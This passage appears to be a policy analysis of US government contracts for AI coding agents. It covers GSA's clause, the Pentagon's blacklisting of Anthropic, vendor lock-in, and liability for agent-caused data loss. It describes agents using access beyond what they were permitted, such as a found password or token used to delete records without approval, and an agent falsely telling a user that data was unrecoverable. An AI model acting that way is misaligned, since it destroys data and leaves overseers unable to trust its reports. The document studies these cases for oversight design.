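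GSA said that vendors would not have to retrain a model or change its weights, so a vendor could keep a refusal trained into the model but might have to remove a written instruction or a filter. This is backwards, because a vendor can explain, adjust or switch off a written rule much more easily than a trained refusal. The draft would have given vendors a reason to put their limits where customers can't inspect them. It also required contractors to report, within seven days, changes that materially weakened "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" on lawful use, so GSA evidently valued some of the limits that another paragraph of the draft might have removed.

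Who sets a limit should depend on whether it concerns the purpose of the code or the risk of an action. An elected government has a strong claim to decide what the code is for, which is what a rule against weapons work restricts. A rule that an agent must ask before it deletes a database addresses a risk that exists whatever the purpose. The agency might reasonably replace that rule with its own control, such as a credential that can't delete anything, but removing it without a replacement would be reckless.

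Refusals to write exploits fall between the buyer's control and the vendor's. The vendor may be unable to tell a military tester from a criminal, but the government knows who its testers are. A contract could let the agency name approved users, and the vendor would turn off the refusals for them.

Vendors can also abuse the distinction by presenting a commercial or political preference as a safety measure. A buyer should ask for the reason behind each limit and the test results that support it.

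### What vendors' own reports tell a buyer

Those test results will usually come from the vendor. In its March draft, GSA asked for "existing commercial documentation", including system cards, the reports that vendors publish on a model's abilities, tests and known faults. Using existing documents keeps costs down, but the vendor has chosen what to test and publish. A system card mainly describes a model, not an agent with a particular agency's tools and permissions. It might report how often the model writes insecure code, but it can't show whether an agent can delete the agency's backups.

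*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that contractors demonstrate compliance through flowdowns, attestations from subcontractors and records of their own checks. Some of this evidence will be second-hand, because an attestation lets a prime contractor pass on what a model maker has said about itself, with little means of verifying it. The final clause keeps the seven-day duty to report a worse model, but vendors can report only what their own monitoring detects.

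The government's right to run its own automated tests, which GSA has also kept, is more valuable. The March draft allowed tests of the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which for a coding agent would include its tools and permissions. Baker Botts objected that vendors would have no way to see or challenge the methods before the government acted on the results. GSA has good reason to keep the tasks secret, since a vendor that knew them could train its model to pass. That doesn't justify hiding the results, which GSA could share along with a general description of its methods.

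An agency could base a test on past accidents. It could build a throwaway copy of a system, leave a powerful access token in an unrelated file, and count how often the agent uses it. The result would be a better guide to the risk of another incident like PocketOS than a general safety score.

Most of the public argument about testing has been about political bias. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", but GSA removed most references to those principles from the final clause. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the change, while Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that the government still has the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", which people could define differently.

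This matters little for most code, but GSA kept one duty that could be useful. Contractors must make reasonable efforts to have a model prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty when asked for factual information. Replit's agent failed to do this when it wrongly told its user that the deleted data could not be recovered.

### Are contracts the right place to decide?

Some critics think neither the buyer nor the vendor should set the terms. Contracts bind only the parties, who often negotiate in private. The people whose records are in a benefits database have no say in the terms, and another agency may buy the same agent under different terms. A new administration can also rewrite a standard clause without a vote in Congress.

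Baker Botts made a legal version of this argument against the March draft. GSA had allowed 14 days for comments, through a blog, although procurement policies with a significant effect outside an agency normally require 60 days. The draft's most aggressive provisions rested on the government's general power to buy economically and efficiently, without specific authorization from Congress. The firm also warned that GSA's terms could conflict with other laws. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to have safeguards that GSA might have treated as discretionary policies.

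GSA's process became more open after that. It published the June draft in the Federal Register, held a public listening session, and received more than 75 comments over the summer. Some of those comments changed the text. Tillipman had proposed protecting records that together reveal how the government works, even if no single record does, and the final clause has a very similar definition. This definition suits coding agents well, since their prompts can also reveal how the government works when read together. However, GSA made the clause binding before formal rulemaking had begun.

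The complaint about private negotiation is much stronger against the Pentagon's other transactions. Outsiders can read GSA's clause and object to it, but they can't see what limits the vendors kept in the May 2026 agreements.

Contracts suit the practical details of coding agents, such as command logs, notice of model changes and who may switch off a safeguard, because these vary between systems and change too fast for a statute. Contracts are a poor way to decide whether an agent may work unattended on weapons software, since one vendor's refusal doesn't bind other vendors, and the government can buy elsewhere without keeping a promise it made to one of them. A law or published policy would apply to all vendors and government purchases, and to contractors that use an agent without selling it. But either could take years to write, and agencies are signing contracts now.

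## What happens when an agency depends on one vendor?

An agency can usually replace a coding agent's settings within weeks, but replacing its security approvals can take many months, and relearning code that only the agent has worked on may take even longer. The government's break with Anthropic in early 2026 showed how little warning an agency may get. Some civilian agencies cut off Anthropic's Claude models almost immediately, and the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove them.

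### What ties a team to its agent

Instruction files are the easiest thing to replace. Most of their contents, such as how to run the tests and which folders are off limits, apply to any agent. Other parts were written for a specific model. A team may have added a line because its model kept deleting comments, and a different model may not need it. Permission settings and custom commands are often in the vendor's own format, so somebody has to rewrite them. A small team could do that in days, but it would then need to check that the new agent follows the same rules. A set of 50 past tasks with known good results would make that check much quicker.

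Security approvals are slower to replace, and spending more money does not speed up the process much. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance followed 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A rival without a clearance would have to start from the beginning. The delay is shorter if an agency rents several models through one approved cloud service, because adding a model to an approved system typically needs no new authorization. An agency that has approved one vendor's complete product would have to redo more of the approval work to switch.

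Code that staff no longer understand is the hardest problem to reverse, but it makes an agency depend on agents in general more than on one vendor, because a competing agent can read, explain and change the same code. Staff have to work out the code themselves if the agency loses every agent, perhaps because it moves the program to a disconnected network. They may also have to work out the reasons for a design if these exist only in session logs on the old vendor's servers. Finding out why a payroll program rejects some records, for example, could take months in a large system. The evidence that staff lose this skill is still mostly opinion, but a team can test itself by fixing one real fault a month without the agent.

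An agency that accepts a low introductory price can easily escape a later increase only if switching vendors is cheap. Suppose an agency has 2,000 developers and would spend $600,000 on new settings, testing and retraining if it switched. That is $300 per developer, so the current vendor can charge about $25 more per developer per month than a rival before the agency could recover the cost of switching within a year. Halving the switching cost would also halve this premium. The agency could also fix the renewal price in the original contract.

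### The dispute over Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude through the data company Palantir since November 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted that it and its contractors be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

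Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets alone, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do. The Pentagon said no company should be able to veto military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that account is accurate, the Pentagon's worry is understandable, because a commander may not have time to call. Anthropic denied seeking any role in military decisions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

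Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the terms. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused.

A Pentagon team that used Claude to repair a payroll program risked losing access to Claude over a disagreement about weapons and surveillance, even though neither of the two limits concerned writing software.

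On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The General Services Administration immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Treasury had removed them from its systems by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause work it funded that used the models. On March 2 the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", work that an agency would do better to complete before it loses a supplier.

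On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by around September 1, and to write the ban into current and future contracts with defence companies. The removal was apparently still unfinished on September 25, when *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that a new ruling allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude. A court injunction against part of the government's action may explain some of the delay.

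### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, in separate letters that the company received on March 4. The government had never applied this designation to an American company. Differences between the two laws, which look similar, decided the court cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
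| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Ruling | Unlawful (district court, August 27) | Lawful (appeals court, September 25) |
| Designation now in force? | No | Yes |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 covers covert attacks, so a company that openly insists on a contract term is not an "adversary". The Pentagon had not explained which milder measures it considered. The risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, although the Pentagon's regulations assign that job to its intelligence under secretary.

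The Pentagon's reasons had also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach, alter or stop a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not dispute this, and its lawyers then argued that the danger was in future versions. Lin also pointed to a March 4 email, sent the day after the formal designation, in which Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

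Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that Anthropic builds limits into Claude and that these had stopped government tasks more than once. In one case, probably in 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice. A later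 dispute over Claude's role in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

The D.C. Circuit majority held that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. It found any failure to give notice harmless because Anthropic later saw the evidence and challenged it without success. On free speech, it concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

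Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not honest, open restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts can both be right about the definitions, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Their conclusions on free speech are harder to reconcile. In his memo, the main document behind the designations, Michael complained about both Anthropic's contract terms and its "hostile manner through the press", so each court could find support in it.

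The majority's best argument is that the Pentagon depends on Anthropic for new versions of Claude. Anthropic can't change an installed copy, but the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the case, argued that a vendor's power to withhold or alter important technology is a risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. Every vendor poses this risk, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The risk is a good reason to have an alternative to each supplier, but a weaker reason to bar a single supplier from other companies' contracts.

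On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and an American company less protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups receive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The section 4713 designation stands until a court decides otherwise.

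### Can a contractor still use Claude Code?

At a hearing in March, Lin asked the government's lawyer about a contractor that uses Claude Code under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The lawyer agreed that the section 3252 designation would not prohibit this. Lin has since struck down that designation, so the concession no longer helps contractors much. They need to know whether section 4713 covers the same use.

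In practice, a ban on Anthropic under section 4713 probably extends to contractors' use of Claude Code, although the law is unsettled. Section 4713 lets an agency bar a supplier from its contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work. An ordinary software subscription isn't obviously a subcontract, so a contractor could argue that it may keep using Claude Code. But the law firm A&O Shearman warned in *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* that section 4713 extends beyond formal subcontracts. On an aggressive reading of FAR 52.204-30, a standard purchasing clause, the ban may reach Claude Code, because the clause concerns products that a company uses "as part of the performance" of a contract, which fairly describes a coding agent.

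Where that clause applies, a contractor must make reasonable inquiries, report any use within three business days of finding it, and submit a plan to deal with it within ten. Lawyers weren't sure whether it applied. The clause concerns orders issued under the 2018 law that contains section 4713. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, published by the law firm Wiley in the spring, noted that the government had not issued an exclusion order against Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) wrote in July that the designation "may" trigger such duties, and that the legal basis for many of the requests contractors were receiving was unsettled.

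Most other evidence favours the broad reading. MeriTalk reported in April that defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and Huamani described the effect of the September ruling similarly. The D.C. Circuit majority also approved of Hegseth's choice to make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's uses in detail. A company that relies on the narrow reading therefore risks its contract, and should first ask the contracting officer for a written answer.

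*What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggests that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A company that did so would lose the tool even on commercial projects where the Pentagon has no objection to it. But running separate tools for Pentagon and other work costs money, and developers who do both kinds of work will sometimes open the wrong one.

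Existing code is an even harder problem. Trade associations told Lin's court they didn't know whether the Pentagon would reject products that already contained code written by Claude. Small developers had the same worry about open-source libraries. The Pentagon could use its new record of models to identify the affected programs, but not necessarily the lines that Claude wrote. Removing such code would be expensive and would do little for security, because Anthropic can't alter finished code and the Pentagon can review it for flaws like any other code.

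The exclusion also hurt companies that had no part in the dispute. The trade associations described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and a "compliance crisis", and said some members would have to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon work. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation and described the harm as "relatively contained" and falling on one company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The associations' evidence suggests that the harm was wider. CCIA, a technology trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling has left contractors less certain about what counts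 as a supply chain risk.

### Two other shocks in 2026

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from all customers. They returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This interruption was much easier to handle than the March exclusion because Anthropic's older models stayed available, and the developers in Hua's study seem to have lost little by switching to one.

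Those developers worked on public projects and could change models immediately. A government team could switch that quickly only if security staff had already approved the older model for its data. Approving two models from the same vendor at the start takes little effort and protects against this kind of loss, but it would not have helped in March.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, bought the coding tool Cursor this year and had renamed it Grok Build by early December, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026). Cursor ran other companies' models as well as its own. PocketOS, for example, used it with Claude. An agency might have chosen Cursor to avoid depending on a single model maker, but the tool now belongs to a company that makes competing models. Even if SpaceX keeps offering rivals' models, it sets their prices in the tool and decides how soon to add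 new ones.

The change of name also means updating any security files, lists of approved software and contracts that refer to Cursor. Staff need to check whether the new owner has changed where code goes or who can read it. A contract should require advance notice of a sale and let the agency leave without a penalty if the new owner is unacceptable. Without the right to leave, the agency may have to pay until the subscription ends.

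### What it costs to keep a way out

A second supplier gives an agency the most complete protection. Hegseth could do without Claude partly because, as he told Anthropic, the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. The agency pays for extra licences, a second security approval and another set of instruction files. If 200 of the 2,000 developers in the earlier example had a second tool at $50 each a month, the extra licences would cost $120,000 a year. Those developers would need to use it regularly for real work, because an untested backup may fail when the agency needs it.

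The second tool must also be independent of the first. Two coding tools that both use Claude would have stopped at the same time in March, and two models inside Cursor would both have come under the new owner's control. An agency should therefore list the tool, the model and the cloud host separately, and check whether the second tool shares any of them with the first.

An agency needs its instruction files, permission settings, prompts and command logs in formats that other software can read. This costs little if the agency asks for it before signing the contract. The Pentagon's September instruction, 8430.01, only recommends a data export term. The agency can rely less on that term if it keeps the files in its own repository and copies the logs out every night, but it then has to pay to store and protect the copies.

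The instruction also recommends exit assistance. For a coding agent, the most useful help is continued access at the old price, for instance for six months, while the agency tests a replacement. Vendors will probably charge for this, either openly or through a higher subscription price. Amodei offered such help freely, but an agency shouldn't count on goodwill from a vendor it is about to drop. An exit assistance term also won't help if the vendor goes bankrupt or if the government orders the vendor to stop, as it did in June.

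Unlimited rights in the delivered code let another company take over its maintenance. The same rights should cover the contractor's instruction files, tests and build scripts, which a new team would otherwise have to reconstruct. Contractors may ask for more money, especially if they reuse the same files for other customers, and some may refuse to bid. An agency could accept a narrower licence for the reusable parts.

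Once an agency has a copy of an open-weight model, the vendor can't withdraw it, and a new owner of the vendor can't change it. However, the agency has to buy or rent the hardware, install security updates and employ people who can run the model, which will usually be less capable than the best commercial ones. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so rules against foreign control may narrow the choice.

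An installed copy of a closed model offers some of the same security. Anthropic says it could not switch off the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems, and this is undisputed. But no installed copy protects an agency if its own government orders the model removed, which is how the Pentagon lost Claude. For most teams, an open-weight model makes more sense as a fallback than as the main tool. Even a modest one could help staff understand unfamiliar code while the agency looks for a new supplier.

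## Who answers when an agent makes a damaging change?

Several people and companies are usually responsible, each for something different. The prime contractor normally has to explain the change and redo the faulty work. The contract determines who pays for the damage, and often the government does. People are unlikely to face criminal charges unless they meant to cause harm or lied about it.

The Pentagon's software instruction makes developers and their teams "fully accountable" for code they generate with AI. That settles less than it seems to, because accountability can mean at least four things:

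- explanation: finding out what happened and telling the people affected
- discipline: a penalty that an employer imposes on a person, or a customer on a company
- payment: bearing the cost of the damage
- legal liability: a criminal conviction, a penalty for fraud, or a court order to compensate someone who was hurt

Naming the developer as responsible makes it easier to get an explanation and to discipline someone, since the developer can't simply blame the agent. It helps much less with recovering the money, because few developers could cover a loss of several million dollars and the instruction gives nobody a right to collect it from them. The instruction also doesn't create a crime or a right to sue.

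### The erased maintenance records

Suppose a prime contractor maintains the program that an Army unit uses to track inspections and parts on 40 helicopters. A developer asks a coding agent to remove duplicate entries from the database. Mechanics inspect the same part many times, but the agent's script treats those inspections as duplicates and deletes all but the latest. The test database contains few repeat inspections, so the tests pass. The script runs on the live database and nobody notices for 20 days. The backups go back only 14 days, so the contractor can't use them to restore the deleted records.

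Correcting the script costs $20,000, but the Army spends $4 million re-inspecting the helicopters and rebuilding their histories from paper. Who answers for the damage depends partly on how the script reached the live database.

| | Contractor employee approved it | Government reviewer approved it | Model update led the agent to skip approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Prime contractor | Prime contractor and the reviewer | Prime contractor, which needs the vendor's help |
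| Discipline | The employee and the company | The reviewer and perhaps the company | The company, and whoever left the database within the agent's reach |
| Payment | Contractor redoes the work; the $4 million depends on the contract | The same, but the government's claim is weaker | Contractor answers first and may recover a little from the vendor |
| Legal liability | Unlikely without intent or fraud | Unlikely, though a service member could face a court-martial | Unlikely without intent or fraud |

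### How acceptance affects the $4 million

Under the long-standing standard clauses, the government can inspect a contractor's work and, if it falls short, have it redone at no extra charge or pay less for it. These remedies cover the $20,000 script, but the $4 million is harder to recover.

Acceptance is an authorized official's formal agreement that the work meets the contract. For delivered products it is normally final, except in cases of fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and latent defects. A defect is latent if it existed at acceptance and a reasonable inspection would not have found it.

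Whether the script's fault was hidden is debatable. The contractor could argue that anyone reading the script could see the line that keeps only the latest entry. The government could reply that its officials reasonably relied on the tests, and that the test data concealed the problem. A court or appeals board would ask what kind of inspection the contract required.

Even if the government wins that argument, it may recover only the cost of the script. Another standard clause exempts contractors from paying for damage to government property that defects in their work cause after acceptance. The government in effect insures itself, since contractors would otherwise add the price of the risk to their bids. The exemption does not apply if the contractor's managers acted in bad faith, and the contractor must still pay whatever its insurance covers. Contracts for commercial products and services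 usually exclude consequential damages from defects in accepted work, which has a similar effect.

Automated pipelines can run code before the government has formally accepted it. The script ran within minutes of the merge, but the official who accepts the contractor's work may not sign for it until the end of the month. In that case, the records were lost before acceptance, so the clause on later damage may not protect the contractor, and the government has a reasonable claim to the whole $4 million. If the contract treats a merge as acceptance, the claim could fall to $20,000 or less. Lawyers might also dispute whether erased data counts as "property", since the term fits a damaged helicopter more clearly than a missing inspection record.

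A contract for work done with coding agents should therefore state what counts as acceptance and who pays to restore lost data. The contracting officer has to check the wording in the contract itself, because the overhaul of the purchasing rules may have changed it.

### If a contractor employee approved the change

The prime contractor owes the contracting officer an explanation. To give one, it needs the developer's original request, the script, the test results, the name on the approval and the pipeline's log. The Army must also explain what happened, because federal agencies must report the unauthorized destruction of government records to the National Archives.

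Only the company can discipline its employee. The government can ask the company to take the employee off the contract, give it a poor performance rating or, in a serious case, bar it from new contracts. Whether the employee deserves punishment depends on the company's review rules and how much time it allowed for each review. An employee who ignored a rule that deletions must be tested on a copy of the live data more clearly deserves punishment than one who had only eight minutes to review each request.

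Payment depends on the acceptance date, the contract's terms and the contractor's insurance policy. The employee almost certainly pays nothing.

Carelessly approving an agent's damaging change is not normally a crime. The federal laws on damaging computers and destroying records generally require some intent when the person had permission to use the system. Muneeb Akhter's deletions at Opexus were a crime because he meant to do them and no longer had permission. If an employee who carelessly approved a change discovered the loss and altered the logs to hide it, prosecutors would have a much stronger case. Their evidence would be copies of the logs that the employee couldn't edit.

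### If a government reviewer approved it

Approving a script makes it harder for the government to recover its money, because the contractor will argue that an official saw the script and approved it, so the defect was not hidden. A reviewer who read every line and missed the defect may hurt the government's claim more than one who never opened the file, because the careful reading shows that the government had a chance to find it.

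An approval in the code repository doesn't necessarily count as acceptance under the contract. A contracting officer's representative receives an appointment letter that sets the limits of their authority, and that letter may be the most important piece of evidence. If it doesn't authorise the representative to accept work, their approval probably wasn't acceptance. Investigators should also recover what the reviewer saw on the screen, because an agent's summary that read "removes duplicate entries" would support the government's argument that the defect was hidden.

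The reviewer has to explain the approval, and the contractor still has to explain the script. A supervisor can discipline the reviewer, but the decision should depend on what the reviewer could reasonably have noticed.

Government employees rarely pay for honest mistakes at work. If an outsider sues over an employee's negligence on the job, federal law normally makes the United States the defendant instead. Military rules can make personnel pay for property they lose through negligence, but usually no more than about a month's pay. A service member who reviews an agent's change carelessly can face a court-martial for neglecting a duty, while a civilian reviewer who makes the same mistake has generally committed no crime.

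### If a model update took the agent outside its limits

Suppose instead that the team allows its agent to open merge requests but not to merge them or touch the live database. The vendor updates the model overnight. The next day the agent finds a database password in an old configuration file, much as the agent at PocketOS found and used a token, and runs the script itself without anyone's approval.

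The prime contractor answers to the government, because it can't normally excuse poor work by blaming a supplier. How much blame the contractor deserves depends on what restricted the agent's access. If the agent could read a working database password and the only safeguard was an instruction not to use the password, the contractor left the database exposed. The vendor deserves more of the blame if the agent broke through a properly configured barrier.

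To show that the update caused the deletion, the contractor needs the exact times of both, the agent's settings on both days, and a test. The contractor could rebuild the situation with invented data and run the task 100 times on each version of the model. If the old version never used the password and the new one used it 15 times, the update almost certainly changed the agent's behaviour. But the contractor can't run this test if the vendor has withdrawn the old version, so the subscription should require the vendor to keep each version available for a few months after replacing it.

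The vendor knows what it changed in the model, and the contractor knows how it set up the agent. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the European Union's AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents widen such knowledge gaps between companies. They call the wider difficulty the "many hands problem" and conclude that duties based on what providers disclose do not adequately solve it. The Pentagon is worse off in one respect, because it may have no contract with the vendor and so no right to ask what changed in the model.

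The contractor can discipline whoever left the password in the file, or the manager who allowed automatic updates without testing, but it has no power over the vendor's staff.

The contractor is also unlikely to get much money back from the vendor. Commercial software licences often exclude lost data and limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. If the contractor pays for 30 users at $100 a month, the limit is $36,000, or less than 1% of the $4 million. A large customer might negotiate a higher limit, but a small contractor on a standard subscription probably can't. Criminal charges are unlikely unless somebody at the vendor meant the model to do harm.

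### When the contract is an other transaction

The legal position is less predictable under an other transaction, the kind of agreement the Pentagon now prefers for much of its software. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that these agreements fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, which sets the procedure for disputes under ordinary federal contracts. The parties can copy that procedure into their agreement, but they don't have to. They have rights to terminate, settle disputes and obtain remedies only as far as they negotiated them.

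In the helicopter case, the government might have no standard right to free rework and no standard exception for hidden defects. It could still claim that the contractor broke the agreement, but the two sides would first have to argue about what a short document meant. The government could avoid that argument by negotiating a term that makes the contractor pay for lost data up to $5 million, though the contractor would probably charge for it.

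Tillipman also notes that when the government gets a model through another company's product, the terms may be spread over several contracts. The Pentagon's agreement with the prime contractor could require seven years of logs while the vendor's licence allows the vendor to delete them after 30 days.

She adds that enforcement under federal contracts mostly comes after the event, and that the remedy is usually money. She was writing about limits on surveillance and weapons, but the point also applies to lost records, because a payment two years later would not have returned the helicopters to service.

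### Untrue statements about security

The government has a stronger claim if the contractor misrepresented its security. For example, the investigation might find that the company had run its agents under an administrator's account for a year, and during that time had affirmed that it met the Pentagon's security requirements, which include least privilege.

Under the False Claims Act, the government would have to prove that the statement was false, that it mattered to the decision to pay, and that the company knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The best evidence would be the self-assessment, the account settings on the day somebody signed it, and any message in which an engineer warned a manager. An employee can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, so an engineer whose manager ignored a warning has a reason to come forward.

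The government can recover triple its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. To recover triple the $4 million, it would have to show that the false statement led to the deletion. That link is plausible if the administrator's account let the agent reach the live database, but not if the script went through the normal pipeline with a proper approval. The Act also covers payments under other transaction agreements, where the government may have few other remedies.

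These cases already happen without agents. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle one. The company had reported a security score of 104 out of 110. A consultant later told it that the true score was minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct the record. A contractor that switches on a coding agent after its assessment could be in a similar position if it learns that its old answers are no longer true and affirms them anyway.

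### If someone is hurt

The maintenance program calculates a part's flying hours by adding up its past entries, so a worn part can look almost new after the script deletes most of those entries. Suppose a helicopter flies with an overdue part during the 20 days before anyone notices the deletions, the part fails, and a crew member is injured.

The crew member generally can't sue the government. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred such claims for injuries connected with military service. The crew member could sue the contractor instead, but the contractor may raise the government contractor defence.

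The defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that the maker of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if three things are true:

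1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning is that the government chose the design, so its suppliers should not have to pay for that choice. But a request to "remove duplicate entries" is hardly a precise specification. If the contract also required the software to keep every inspection record, the software didn't conform, and the defence fails.

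The contractor has a better argument if a government reviewer studied the exact script and approved it. Lower courts have looked for a real decision by the government, not just a formal sign-off, so the reviewer's notes and the length of the review would matter. The contractor would also have to show that it disclosed any earlier deletions by the same agent. Even then it might lose, because *Boyle* concerned the design of equipment, and courts have not agreed on how far the defence extends to other work.

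The defence protects contractors from claims by injured people, not from the government's own claim for the $4 million. A careful government review could leave the crew member with nobody to sue, except perhaps the vendor.

### Who should hold the power to approve?

Code.mil's AI4SDLC Working Group says the person who reviews and approves AI-generated work is accountable for it. On teams that include contractors, it wants approval authority to follow the government's chain of oversight instead of defaulting to the nearest engineer who can read the code. It also says programs should write down, for each autonomy level, which approvals must come from government staff and which may come from contractors.

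This is good advice for the helicopter database. An Army maintenance officer would know that repeat inspections are not duplicates, but a programmer might not. The officer also has less reason to hurry than an engineer whose employer wants to deliver. But a government approval can weaken the government's claim for money and strengthen the contractor's defence. The contract can deal with the first problem by stating that a merge approval is not acceptance and does not excuse hidden defects.

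A more serious objection is that the reviewer may be blamed despite having had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

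A similar question of responsibility arose after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. The safety driver, who had not been watching the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Federal investigators had also criticized Uber's safety culture, but nobody else at the company faced charges.

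A contracting officer's representative could easily end up in this position. Many do the job on top of other duties, and many can't read code. Suppose one of them gets 120 approval requests a day, each with a confidently worded summary, while a program manager wants the release by Friday. The log will show the representative's name, but not who chose the number of agents, built the unrealistic test database or decided to keep backups for only 14 days, even though that last decision turned a bad script into a $4 million loss.

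A named person must have the authority to refuse an agent's change. Otherwise the change goes live by default, and everyone involved can say that stopping it was someone else's job. Without a reviewer, there would be no scapegoat, but the last chance to prevent the damage would also be lost.

That reply is persuasive only if the reviewer can refuse a change. To do so, the reviewer needs enough time, information they can understand, and the power to stop the change without permission. The program manager may be allowed to overrule a refusal, but should then sign for the change personally.

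A real veto creates its own problems. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials whose agencies let data protection and security units veto digital projects. Several described relations between these units and project teams as adversarial, and some teams cut back their plans before asking for approval. Oversight also tended to end once a project was approved, which is a poor fit for an agent that makes new changes every day. Six interviews in one country are thin evidence, though the pattern is probably familiar to others who have sought security approval.

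Schmitz and colleagues recommend designing oversight screens with the non-technical staff who will use them. For the helicopter database, the pipeline could run the script on a copy of the live data and show the reviewer one line: "This change deletes 61,000 inspection records for 40 helicopters." A maintenance officer who has never written a program could refuse that change in ten seconds. An officer who approved it anyway could not reasonably claim to be taking the blame for something outside their control.

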